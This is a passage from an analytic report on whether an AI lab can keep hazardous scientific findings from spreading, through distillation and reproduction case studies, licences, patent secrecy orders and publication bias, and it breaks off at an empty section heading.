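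Gaps in what the laboratory publishes would also weaken a copy. If a question depends on five mechanisms and the laboratory has published a random 80% of its theories, a copier has about a one in three chance of having all five (0.8^5 ≈ 33%). If the laboratory withheld its most hazardous theories, the copy would be weakest on those subjects, though a copier could try to fill the gaps with the methods people use on redacted papers.

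Even a partial copy could be dangerous, because its owner would not have to install a guardrail or log the questions people ask it. The safety case for the original model would not cover the copy, since whoever builds it might train it with rewards for the effects of its answers.

### How others reproduced AlphaGo Zero

Go is the clearest example of learning inference from a theory alone. In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules of the game and became superhuman by playing against itself. DeepMind did not release the weights. Six days later the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released Leela Zero, an open program that followed the paper closely. He estimated that recomputing the weights would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware, so volunteers shared the work, usually on more than 500 computers at a time. Leela Zero eventually became superhuman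 too.

*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes a faster reproduction at Facebook. The team rebuilt AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and trained it on 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs). The system became superhuman in nine days and generated about 20 million games over the full 16-day run. An earlier prototype had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals.

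DeepMind's papers left out some details that Tian and colleagues needed to reproduce the program. For instance, they had to choose their own value for how strongly the program should favour unexplored moves. These omissions slowed the reproduction but did not prevent it.

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, a later program that surpassed ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computing.

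| Program | Hardware | Total computing |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 5,000 of Google's own chips (TPUs) for several days | About 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks | About 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo | About 27 GPUs for 19 days | About 1.4 GPU-years |

If a GPU cost $2 an hour to rent, ELF OpenGo's training run would have cost about $1.3 million and KataGo's about $25,000. Some of KataGo's improvements were specific to Go, but most of those Wu tested could apply to other subjects. A laboratory that relies on the expense of training to stop others from rebuilding its inference machine should therefore expect that protection to weaken.

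The Go programs are good evidence that a network can learn to use a theory from simulated data alone, but weaker evidence that publishing a theory is enough for others to copy the model. People had known the rules of Go for centuries, yet the reproductions began only after DeepMind published its method. The rules are also exact and complete, so simulated games are the same as real ones. A theory of how cells respond to a drug would leave things out, so a network trained on simulations from it would learn how cells behave in the theory rather than how real cells behave.

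### How others reproduced AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. DeepMind described it in a paper in May 2024 but at first let outsiders use the model only through a website. It offered the weights to approved non-commercial users that November. By then the American company Chai Discovery had released a similar model, Chai-1. Another open model, Boltz-1, appeared after Chai-1, according to a review of Chai-1 on PREreview, a site for comments on scientific preprints. The Chinese company ByteDance released a third, Protenix, with its training code.

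All three groups could train on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures determined by experiment. Chai-1 also differed from the original model. According to Chai Discovery, it keeps most of its accuracy without comparing a protein to its evolutionary relatives, a step many such models need, and it can also use laboratory measurements.

Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, give the fullest account of a reproduction. They started from the technical supplement to DeepMind's paper and changed the design where they thought they could improve it. For the first 53,000 of 68,000 training steps, they drew half their examples from the Protein Data Bank and half from about 270,000 predicted structures. The predicted structures came from AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind had released freely, and made up about 39% of the examples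 over the whole run.

Boltz-1 therefore learned partly from an earlier model's published predictions, though not from AlphaFold 3's. According to Wohlwend and colleagues, AlphaFold 3 needed about four times as much computing, and Boltz-1 performed about as well as the best commercial models across a range of tests.

Later comparisons still found AlphaFold 3 ahead. *Accelerating Biomolecular Modeling with AtomWorks and RF3* introduced another open model in 2025 that narrowed the lead but did not eliminate it. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* puts Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, slightly below AlphaFold 3 in accuracy. The lead was larger on some tasks, such as predicting how antibodies attach to their targets, where *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens*, a 2026 review, reports that AlphaFold 3 did significantly better than other models, with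 a success rate of 47.9%.

Once an open copy exists, developers can train further models on its predictions. *BoltzGen*, a paper on a system for designing molecules that bind to a chosen target, reports training on predictions from both AlphaFold 2 and Boltz-1. Restrictions on AlphaFold 3's predictions matter less when developers can get similar predictions from a model without those restrictions.

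The groups that reproduced AlphaFold 3 had public data and, as in Go, a detailed description of the method. A laboratory that published a scientist AI's theories but not its methods would give a copier less to work with. The laboratory would be in a weaker position if the method leaked or others worked it out, because the copier could then use the theories to generate as much simulated data as its resources allowed.

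### Does imitation transfer ability?

Simulating a theory's consequences doesn't teach a model how to invent theories, so a copier who wanted the theory generator would need another approach. The obvious one is distillation, and the best evidence on how well it works comes from language models.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers to be as good as or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the imitation models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT unless their training data included many similar questions. They had mostly learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style. Starting from a stronger model helped much more than training on more of ChatGPT's answers.

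Similarly, a model trained on published theories might learn to write statements that look like good theories but do not fit the data. But training on many answers to one kind of question did improve performance on that kind, so a laboratory that published thousands of theories about one family of proteins might help others build a good theory generator for that family.

Imitation worked much better when the training data included reasoning records, the text that a model writes while it works through a problem. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on a Google model's reasoning records and answers for only 1,000 questions. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 8 correct answers out of 30 to 17. Two of the nine extra answers came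 from making the model think for longer.

DeepSeek (2025) did the same on a much larger scale in *DeepSeek-R1*. It used its R1 model to produce most of a set of 800,000 training examples, about 600,000 of which involved reasoning, and trained smaller open models on the set. For comparison, it trained a model of the same size without R1's examples, by trial and error with rewards for correct answers.

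| Model | Examples from a stronger model | Score on the 2024 AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 26.7% |
| s1-32B | 1,000 | 56.7% |
| Qwen 32B, trained by trial and error | None | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 800,000 | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model | Not applicable | 79.8% |

The scores are not perfectly comparable, because the projects started from different versions of Qwen and tested their models differently. There were also only 30 questions, so each one is worth more than three percentage points. Even so, the distilled model came within about seven points of R1, which has roughly 20 times as many parameters.

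A common reply is that the records brought out abilities these models already had and taught them little. Muennighoff and colleagues favour this explanation of their result. Qwen had been trained on trillions of words and word fragments, including a great deal of reasoning, and 1,000 examples could hardly have taught it mathematics from scratch. When they trained it on all 59,000 examples they had collected, it got only one more AIME question right than with the selected 1,000, before being given any extra thinking time.

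The reply may not hold for larger sets of records. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) let models try each problem many times. Given enough attempts, the original models solved at least as many problems as versions trained by trial and error, which suggests this training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. But a distilled model solved problems its original version did not, so it seems to have learned something new from its teacher.

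If reasoning records from a withheld scientist AI only bring out abilities that other models already have, they will mainly help rival laboratories with strong models. If the records can also teach new methods of reasoning, weaker groups could benefit too. All of these experiments used mathematics or other questions with answers that a computer can check, and they used models that are now far behind the best. Nobody has shown that 1,000 reasoning records would transfer the ability to find causal theories in biology.

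### Theories with and without reasoning records

A theory published alone shows which causes the model selected, but not which other candidates it evaluated or why it rejected them. A record of the model's reasoning would provide some of that information, so 1,000 theories with records would probably be much more useful to someone copying the theory generator than 1,000 theories alone.

Withholding the records would not be complete protection, because a rival could try to reconstruct them. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the basic technique in *STaR*. A model writes out its reasoning for many questions with known answers, and its developers train it on the reasoning that led to right answers. On a test of common sense, the trained model performed about as well as one 30 times its size. A rival could treat published theories as the known answers, give its own model the original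 data, and train it on the attempts that arrive at the published theories. This would work only if the rival's model sometimes reached those theories, so it would be least useful for the most original ones.

Anthropic and OpenAI published only a few reasoning records in 2026. Anthropic's record for the AES attack covers one session of a project in which the model produced about a billion tokens (words or parts of words). A session of 100,000 tokens would be one ten-thousandth of that total.

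OpenAI describes its accounts of Astra's ten results as narrations of the model's thinking, so they may leave out failed attempts that the original records would include. These ten accounts, the abridged record for the unit-distance proof, the ten summaries released with the 722 manuscripts, and Anthropic's session total 22 documents, compared with the 1,000 records used to train s1.

Publishing a few records therefore seems unlikely to give away much, but the total could grow quickly. A laboratory that published 10,000 findings a year, each with a record, would pass 1,000 records in a little over five weeks. Adding a record to a mathematical proof gives away less than adding one to a causal theory, because the proof already shows the steps that justify its conclusion.

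A scientist AI's design may make some disclosure hard to avoid, because people need the Explainer's intermediate statements to follow the argument behind an answer. Bengio and colleagues expect training on examples with explanations to make the inference machine's predictions more coherent. The same explanations could help someone copy the model, whether the laboratory published them or gave them to customers with each answer.

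### Licences, fewer records and delay

A laboratory could use a licence to forbid readers from training models on its publications. According to Google DeepMind's request form for the *AlphaFold 3* weights, users may publish and adapt the model's predictions, but they may not use them to train similar models for predicting the structures of biological molecules. They also may not share the weights outside their organisation. Each copy of the weights has a unique identifier, and the company records who downloaded it.

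The same ban on training applies to predictions from the AlphaFold 3 website, according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Server*, and each user can run only 30 jobs a day. At that rate, one user would need almost 25 years to collect 270,000 structures, the number of predictions that helped train Boltz-1. A hundred users together would need 90 days.

Neither measure would work as well for a theory. Readers can copy a published theory without limit, and restating it in their own words would remove any identifier. Copyright generally protects the wording of a theory but not the idea. The laboratory might also never find out that someone had trained a model on simulations based on the theory.

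A strict licence would mostly restrict people who obey it. Scientists often train small models on simulated data because the models run faster than the simulations, and a ban on such training would make this ordinary use of a theory illegal or at least risky. DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* are broader than its terms for AlphaFold 3. They forbid training any machine-learning model on AlphaGenome's output unless the terms expressly allow it. A laboratory protecting a scientist AI could copy the narrower AlphaFold 3 ban on building similar systems, without restricting other research.

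Readers would probably lose less if a laboratory published fewer reasoning records. Most want to know whether a theory is right and how to use it, and they would learn more about that from the data, the predictions and a clear explanation than from a transcript of the model's failed ideas. But the records can help outsiders judge how the model reached a finding, including whether it used somebody else's unpublished work. A laboratory could show the full record to a few independent reviewers and publish an explanation written by people.

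Delaying publication protects a laboratory's lead only while the delay lasts. DeepMind's competitors released Chai-1 about four months after the AlphaFold 3 paper and Boltz-1 about six months after it. A laboratory that held back each theory for a year would keep copiers a year behind on the theories, but training a model would be cheaper by the time the copiers got them. Patients might wait a year longer for a treatment, and scientists might spend that year rediscovering what the laboratory already knew.

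Leaving out the rival theories and their weights would also make the model harder to copy, but it would harm honest readers more than any other restriction, because they could not tell how uncertain the published theory was. A copy built without this information could even be more dangerous, because it would be overconfident.

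## What do patent disclosure and secrecy orders do to an AI-discovered invention?

To get a patent, an inventor has to explain the invention well enough for others to reproduce it, and the patent office normally publishes the explanation. The main exception is a secrecy order, in which the US government forbids an inventor to disclose an invention. Neither rule gives the government much control over a scientist AI's theories, because nobody can patent a theory and officials screen only inventions that someone tries to patent.

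### What an inventor has to publish

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time, usually 20 years from filing, in exchange for a public description. According to NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation*, the United States has encouraged this exchange since 1790 in the belief that open information leads to further inventions. Nestor (2026) explains in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that the description must let a person of ordinary skill in the field make and use the invention, a requirement called enablement. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) usually publishes an application 18 months after filing, even if it has not decided whether to grant the patent.

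The enablement requirement makes redaction nearly impossible, because a patent that leaves out an essential step may be invalid. Anyone, including a foreign government, can read the published description. *Every Patent Is a Spy Report* (Keller, 2026) calls patent filings the world's largest open-source intelligence database. An applicant who notices a hazard can withdraw the application before it is published at 18 months, but then gets no patent.

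A patent must explain how to make and use an invention, but not why it works. A company could therefore patent a compound designed by an opaque model, as long as chemists could make it from the description. An explicit theory is more useful for claiming a whole class of compounds. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), Amgen had disclosed the sequences of 26 antibodies but claimed every antibody that attached to particular parts of a certain protein and blocked it. The Supreme Court rejected the claims because readers would have needed extensive trial and error to find the others. A theory that predicted which antibodies worked might have supported the broader claim. Patent law could therefore reward a company for publishing a general theory, even though such a theory may be more hazardous than a single design.

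The company still could not patent the theory itself. American courts do not allow patents on laws of nature or abstract ideas, including mathematical theorems. In *Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a patent on adjusting a drug's dose according to the level of its breakdown products in a patient's blood. The relationship between that level and the right dose was a law of nature, and the patent added only routine steps. Many theories from a scientist AI would describe similar relationships, so a company would have to patent something built on them, such as a drug or a machine.

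### Who is the inventor when an AI did the work?

An American patent must name a human inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court ruled that only people can be inventors, after computer scientist Stephen Thaler named his AI system as the sole inventor on two patent applications. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025) treats AI as a tool comparable to laboratory equipment. A person must have conceived the invention, which means having "a particular solution to the problem at hand" and not just a goal or a research plan.

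The guidance replaced a 2024 version that used a test for joint inventors to assess people's contributions. Rich and Borella (2025) see the change as one of emphasis, because the court decisions are the same and the office mainly wants examiners to be more favourable to applicants. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, call it a significant policy shift. Mondaq's *USPTO Publishes New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* advises applicants to make sure a person conceived every feature that defines the invention.

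Suppose an engineer asks a scientist AI for a coating that absorbs radio waves, and it returns a complete recipe. The engineer had a goal but the AI found the solution, so on a strict reading nobody conceived the coating and nobody can patent it. If the AI supplied only a theory and the engineer used it to design the coating, the engineer is the inventor. Cases in between are harder, because under the patent office's guidance an AI may "generate ideas" and still be a tool. The office presumes that the people named on an application are the inventors, so a weak claim to inventorship might survive until a rival challenged it in court.

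Other countries may allow a patent application to name an AI as an inventor. An applicant who files abroad first can normally use the foreign filing date in the United States, but the USPTO will not accept that date if the foreign application names an AI as the sole inventor.

Under these rules, the more of the work the AI does, the less confident a company can be of getting a valid patent, and the more reason it has to keep the invention as a trade secret. If it does so, the government will have no patent application to screen.

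### A secrecy order, step by step

Suppose the engineer did design the coating, using the AI's theory of how a class of materials absorbs radio waves. The coating could stop hospital devices interfering with each other or hide military aircraft from radar. The company files a patent application.

USPTO staff compare the application with a list of sensitive subjects. The current list is secret, but the 1971 version covered solar generators and inflatable boats as well as chemical weapons, as Nestor reports. If the coating matches, the office sends the application to a defence agency. According to USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), if the head of the agency decides that publication would harm national security, the patent commissioner must issue a secrecy order, even if the government had no part in the invention.

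| Type of order | Effect |
|---|---|
| Export control | Allows the widest use of the technical data, but no disclosure that would amount to an illegal export |
| Classified | Requires the applicant to treat classified data in the application like any other classified material |
| General | Covers cases that the other two do not fit, including orders from agencies outside the Defense Department |

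Under a secrecy order, the patent office continues to examine the application but does not grant the patent. In peacetime the order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it for a year at a time without limit. According to the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, an order issued during a declared national emergency lasts until six months after the emergency ends, and a wartime order lasts until a year after the fighting stops.

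Anyone who knowingly violates a secrecy order risks up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and the applicant can lose its right to a patent. The applicant can petition the USPTO to end the order or to allow disclosure of the invention to particular people, but the USPTO forwards these petitions to the defence agency that objected to disclosure. The USPTO expects only about five petitions a year to end an order. Applicants may not know why the agency objected, so it can be hard to argue that the agency was wrong.

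The company cannot avoid the order by filing in another country first. For the first six months after an American filing, an applicant needs a licence to file abroad for an invention made in the United States, and an applicant who files without one can lose the American patent. An application to the USPTO counts as a request for the licence. Companies that want to file abroad without an American application have to petition separately, and the office expects about 6,900 such petitions a year.

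The law allows the company to claim compensation, but Nestor recounts that a 1980 congressional report called this right "more illusory than real". Two inventors who sued the Air Force in 2014 settled the next year for $63,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. Compensation depends on whether the invention would have qualified for a patent, so if the AI had conceived the coating, the company might have to keep it secret and receive nothing.

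### How many orders are in force?

At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces the USPTO's figures. Two unofficial sources give figures for 2025. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web article with later additions, gives the total and the numbers of new orders and withdrawals. *Your patent sucks*, a video about secrecy orders, gives the same total and the number of orders on private inventors.

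| Fiscal year | In force at the end | New | Lifted | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

The USPTO's director, Squires (2026), reports that the office received about 475,000 new applications in fiscal 2025. Roughly one in 4,700 therefore led to a secrecy order. According to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025), a former patent commissioner stated in a court case that only a few dozen of the office's roughly 10,000 employees administer the secrecy order system.

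A secrecy order is unlikely, but it can last for decades. At the 2025 rate of 30 a year, lifting all the current orders would take more than 200 years. Even after an order is lifted, the inventor may get no patent. When the Federation of American Scientists asked about the inventions released from secrecy in 2018, the USPTO had no record of any being patented.

From 2020 to 2024, every new secrecy order came from a military, intelligence, energy or space agency, except for nine of foreign origin. No health agency requested one, though the Army might recognise a biological weapon in an application. The system is therefore better suited to the radar coating than to a theory about how viruses escape the immune system.

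### The British system

Mondaq's *The Patent You Can Never Publish* reports that in the United Kingdom, a computer checks every application against keywords and technical thresholds, mostly from the Ministry of Defence. Officials can forbid publication if it might endanger national security "or the safety of the public". This test is broader than the American one and could cover a pathogen with no military use. Even so, 48 of the 61 secrecy orders in 2024 went to the defence industry and only one to a private inventor.

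Those 61 orders came from about 20,000 applications, or one in 330. In the same year the American rate was about one in 1,300. The British rate is higher partly because officials there are cautious and often issue an order before investigating. They used to lift many of these orders after investigating, including 186 in 2013. In 2024 they lifted seven, and 1,151 orders on applications filed since 2000 remain in force.

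British officials must review a secrecy order within nine months of the patent application's filing and at least once a year after that. Withdrawing the application does not end the order, so a company still cannot publish if it changes its mind about the patent.

### Szilard's secret patent

Leo Szilard used the patent system to keep his idea secret. In 1934 he applied for a British patent on the nuclear chain reaction, the idea that later let him quickly see what fission made possible. He offered the patent to the British government for free so that secrecy laws would cover it, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive. The War Office turned him down in October 1935, but the Admiralty accepted in February 1936. The patent remained secret until 1949.

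Szilard's patent stayed secret, but that did not stop physicists in Paris from working out the chain reaction themselves after chemists in Berlin published their discovery of fission. In May 1939 the Paris physicists filed patents on a reactor and an explosive. Szilard's secrecy may still have been useful. If physicists had read his patent in 1936, some, including in Germany, might have started looking for a suitable element sooner. But nobody could have built a bomb from his description, because he did not yet know which element would work.

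The War Office's refusal also shows that a government may not want to keep an invention secret even when the inventor asks. Szilard understood the danger better than the officials did, and the developer of a scientist AI could easily understand the danger of its discoveries better than officials do.

### Two cipher devices in 1978

In October 1977, a foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device that George Davida, a professor there, had invented. Six months later, the USPTO told him the device was under a secrecy order, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). The order came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The university protested, and the government soon lifted the order.

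In *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (1978), Bremer, who had handled the application, wrote that his side had not used the official remedies to get the secrecy order lifted. He credited contacts made by the university's administration. A private inventor without a university's connections would have found this harder.

The second case took longer. In April 1978 the NSA assessed a speech scrambler invented by Carl Nicolai. *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier, 2021) quotes a declassified history showing that the agency's own experts disagreed about whether to classify the device. The engineers and the staff who protect American communications did not think it should be classified. One official pointed out that so many similar systems were already public that it was too late for secrecy. The government imposed a secrecy order anyway. Reason's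 *Data Privacy* reports that the government lifted the order in October, after the inventors went to the press and a senator wrote to the NSA and the Secretary of Commerce on their behalf. The NSA said only that the danger was less severe than it had first thought.

Both orders ended within months because people outside the government complained. That is reassuring when an order is a mistake, but it also means that publicity can influence the outcome. A company with a famous AI model could attract far more attention than Davida did, whether or not its invention was safe.

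### What secrecy costs later inventors

The Second World War provides the best evidence on how secrecy orders affect research. The USPTO issued more than 11,000 of them and lifted nearly all together when the war ended, so an invention from 1940 stayed secret for years longer than one from 1945. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this to study what happened to the inventions and the companies behind them.

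Secret inventions filed in 1945 were cited by later patents 15% more often than those filed in 1940, according to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), which relays an earlier version of the study. Citations are a rough measure of how much later inventors built on a patent. The comparison is suggestive, but the 1945 inventions may also have differed from the 1940 ones in ways unrelated to secrecy.

Companies that received many secrecy orders also moved their patenting to other fields, and this shift lasted until at least 1960. Gross adds in *The manifold impacts of compulsory invention secrecy* that some stopped patenting for a time, especially companies outside the wartime research effort. Companies also could not sell the secret inventions while the orders were in force. But the earlier version of the study, *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*, found that the policy achieved its purpose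 of keeping the technology out of public view.

In *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* (2023), De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri examined secrecy orders under the 1951 law still in force. They matched patents that had been under an order with similar patents that had not, then compared how often later patents cited each group or used similar language. The patents that had been under an order had much less follow-on invention, and the gap did not close after the government lifted the order. But matching cannot remove every difference between the groups, because officials choose which inventions to keep secret and may choose military ones that few civilian inventors would have built on anyway.

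Both studies measured the harm done by secrecy, but neither can show how many enemies would have used the inventions without it, so we cannot tell from them whether the orders were worthwhile. Both also concern devices and materials rather than theories. Keeping a theory secret could do more harm, because later researchers could have applied it to many inventions, but nobody has measured this.

### What the system cannot reach

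The screening happens only if someone files an application. If the company with the radar coating never files, it can sell the coating as a trade secret, and no patent official will examine it for other uses. A competitor could analyse the coating and copy it, but a complicated recipe might stay secret for years.

The company could also publish first. American law gives inventors a year to file after disclosing their own invention, and a reform that took effect in 2013 extended this protection to more kinds of disclosure abroad. The company could therefore post the recipe online in January, apply in November and still get an American patent. Nestor argues that the reform has made secrecy orders less effective for this reason. The NSA's director made a similar point in 1979, saying that an inventor who chose to publish in academic journals would not have faced an order. The main drawback for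 the company would be losing patents elsewhere, since many countries, including China and much of Europe, have much stricter rules on early disclosure.

Finally, the company could have published its theory of how materials absorb radio waves before the engineer designed anything. The theory is not patentable, so the government would have had no application to put under a secrecy order. Suppose the theory applied to 1,000 materials and 5% of them made good coatings. An order on the company's coating would leave 49 others that readers could find using the theory, and the government could screen only those that someone tried to patent.

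A secrecy order would have more effect if it were issued before the theory became public. It would forbid the company to disclose information about the invention, so it could cover any part of the theory that the company had included in its patent application. But the order would bind only people who know of that application, so another laboratory whose AI reached the same theory independently could publish it without breaking the order.

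## Does withholding hazardous findings distort the scientific record?

When a laboratory withholds hazardous findings, readers draw conclusions from the rest, and those conclusions will be wrong if hazardous results differ systematically from harmless ones. In most subjects, hazardous results are probably too rare for their absence to change much, but in a field such as virology or cryptography it could reverse a conclusion. A laboratory can help readers by announcing that results are missing, but this also helps anyone who wants to find those results.

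### How a filter reverses an average

Suppose a laboratory tests twenty changes to a harmless virus that doctors use to carry genes into patients' cells. Ten of the changes help the virus enter cells, each with an effect of +2 on some scale, and ten hinder it, each with an effect of −1. A change that helps this virus might also help a dangerous one, so the laboratory withholds eight of the +2 results.

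All twenty results: (10 × 2 + 10 × −1) / 20 = +0.5

Published results: (2 × 2 + 10 × −1) / 12 = −0.5

Readers who treat the published results as complete will conclude that such changes usually make the virus worse at delivering genes, and may abandon a promising approach to gene therapy. Even though every published result is correct, their average is biased because the chance of publication depended on the result.

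| +2 results withheld | Results published | Published average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 16 | +0.125 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 8 | 12 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | −1 |

If the laboratory had instead withheld eight results at random, readers would have less data but no reason to expect an average that was too high or too low. More data wouldn't fix the problem. With 2,000 changes in the same proportions and the same rule, the 1,200 published results would give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.56 to −0.44, making readers more certain of the wrong answer.

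The distortion depends on how concentrated the hazardous findings are. Removing the same eight results from a collection of 10,000 that averages +0.5 would lower the average only to +0.499. A filter could therefore barely affect most of science and still mislead researchers who study one family of viruses.

Readers also draw conclusions from results that never appear. Cryptographers trust a cipher partly because many people have tried to break it and nobody has published a successful attack. Suppose they start with a 10% chance that a cipher has a serious weakness, and ten years of study would have an 80% chance of finding one if it exists. If researchers publish every attack they find, ten years without one should lower the estimate to about 2%. If they withhold half of their attacks, the right estimate is about 6%, and if they withhold all of them, it is still 10%. Flerov took silence as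 a sign of secrecy, but a cryptographer who doesn't suspect that attacks are being withheld will trust the cipher too much.

### Wasted work and weaker theories

Other laboratories may repeat a withheld experiment because they don't know anyone has done it. That wastes money, as when scientists had to determine the botulinum toxin's sequence a second time. It can also be dangerous, because a team that doesn't expect a hazardous result may not take precautions against it.

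Withholding hazardous findings will make some approaches that are known to fail look like open questions. Suppose a laboratory discovers that a popular vaccine design can't work, because the virus can escape it through one simple change. Explaining the failure would mean describing the change, so the laboratory publishes nothing. Other groups could spend years on the same design and recruit volunteers for trials that have no chance of success.

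Withholding hazardous results can also make a well-supported theory look improbable. Suppose theories A and B start out equally probable. Six experiments give results that are twice as probable under A, and four give results that are twice as probable under B. The full record favours A by 2^6 to 2^4, or four to one, which makes A 80% probable. If the six results that support A are hazardous and the laboratory withholds them all, the remaining four make A only 6% probable. A scientist AI that learned from the published record would also underestimate A, since the weight it gives each theory depends on how well that theory fits the data it has.

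An AI's errors could then widen the gap. *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (Öz, 2026) reports a warning from the computational biologist Thomas Burger about models that fill in missing measurements. A wrong suggestion does limited harm if someone tests it experimentally, but scientists may mistake invented data for evidence. A model trained on the twelve published virus results might fill in the other eight with values near −0.5, when each true value is +2.

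A guardrail could also approve a dangerous request because the filter had kept the mechanism that makes it dangerous out of the guardrail's training data. In principle, a scientist AI could account for the filter, because it is designed to treat a paper as a record of what somebody chose to write and could include a finding's hazard among the causes of that choice. It would still have to estimate how much was missing, which is also hard for human readers.

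### Publication bias and classified science

Publication bias is a similar, well-known problem. Studies that find a clear effect are more likely to reach a journal than studies that find none, so treatments tend to look better than they are. If journals published all ten +2 results from the example and only two of the −1 results, the published average would be +1.5. A hazard filter usually lowers the average instead, because it removes results with effects strong enough to be dangerous.

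The usual remedies for publication bias are hard to apply to hazardous research. In a registered report, a journal agrees to publish a study before anyone knows the result, so it might promise to publish something dangerous. If it broke the promise, anyone who had read the study plan could tell which experiment had produced the hazard.

Competition between scientists also helps less than usual. A researcher who dislikes a rival's theory has a reason to publish evidence against it, which eventually corrects many errors. But every responsible laboratory would withhold the same hazardous results, so even a hundred independent groups could leave the same gap in the literature.

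Classified research is closer to a hazard filter, because officials remove results deliberately and keep them. In *Removing Knowledge*, the historian Peter Galison (2004) judged that the total volume of classified material was certainly no smaller than the Library of Congress, which holds about 7.5 billion pages. He thought it was very probably much larger, although nobody had a good idea of the exact figure. Most of those pages may have nothing to do with science, so the comparison doesn't show how far secrecy distorts research. The studies of wartime and later secrecy orders are better evidence of that, and they found less follow-on invention where the government had kept patents secret.

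In *Agnotology in Action*, a dialogue between the historians Galison and Proctor, Galison describes government secrecy as an "excision of knowledge imposed on society". Proctor studies how industries have produced ignorance about health and the environment. A company that withholds its scientist AI could do both. It might withhold a theory to prevent an epidemic, or call a result hazardous because it showed that one of the company's products was unsafe. Outsiders couldn't tell which had happened from the gap alone.

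### Clark and colleagues on censorship by scientists

Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, define censorship as obstructing scientific ideas "for reasons other than low scientific quality". Withholding a correct but hazardous theory fits this definition, even if the scientists who found it make the decision. Clark and colleagues argue that scientists often do the censoring, mostly to protect themselves, their colleagues or the public.

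Much of the evidence comes from surveys. In one survey of teaching staff at American colleges, 34% said that peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research, and 25% said they were very or extremely likely to censor themselves in academic publications. In a survey of 468 psychology professors, those who believed certain taboo conclusions were true censored themselves more than those who did not. Anyone who judged professional opinion by psychologists' public statements would therefore underestimate support for those conclusions. Clark and colleagues illustrate the danger with a diagram in which most of the evidence counts against a claim but most of the published evidence supports it, as in the virus example.

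They accept that it may be reasonable to weigh harms before publication when those harms are extreme, tangible and scientifically demonstrable, such as nuclear war and pandemics. They object to vaguer standards, such as the one in a *Nature Human Behaviour* editorial, where the editors warned that they might reject or retract papers that could undermine the dignity of human groups. They also cite evidence that people overestimate the harm research will do and underestimate its benefits. If reviewers of a scientist AI's theories made the same error, they would withhold too much.

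The surveys are weak evidence about hazardous biology or cryptography because they mostly concern controversial claims about people, and someone who says they are likely to self-censor has not necessarily withheld a paper. The paper also relies on a database of scholars whom others had tried to punish. The database is kept by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a nonprofit that employed three of the authors. Heterodox Academy, which campaigns for open inquiry, reports in *New Paper on Scientific Censorship* (2023) that 24 of the 39 authors were members. These connections don't make the argument wrong, but evidence from people with other views would make it more convincing.

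The authors do not all agree on how far the argument goes. One author, Stewart-Williams, wrote on his website that the move towards censorship very likely does much more harm than good. The paper concludes more cautiously that censorship may sometimes serve the greater good and that nobody can know when without better data. Another author, al-Gharbi (2023), dismissed a published criticism of the paper as an example of what the paper described, a defence of censorship on prosocial grounds. That may be a fair description, but it doesn't answer the claim that some censorship is justified.

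Clark and colleagues suggest sending journals papers with identical methods but different results, to see which results the editors reject. A version of this test could help expose a company that filters findings dishonestly. A hazard filter is supposed to treat results differently, so an auditor would have to vary something else, for example by giving the company's reviewers pairs of invented findings that were equally hazardous, only one of which would embarrass the company. If the reviewers withheld the embarrassing findings more often, their decisions would depend on more than hazard.

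### An experiment on models that omit findings

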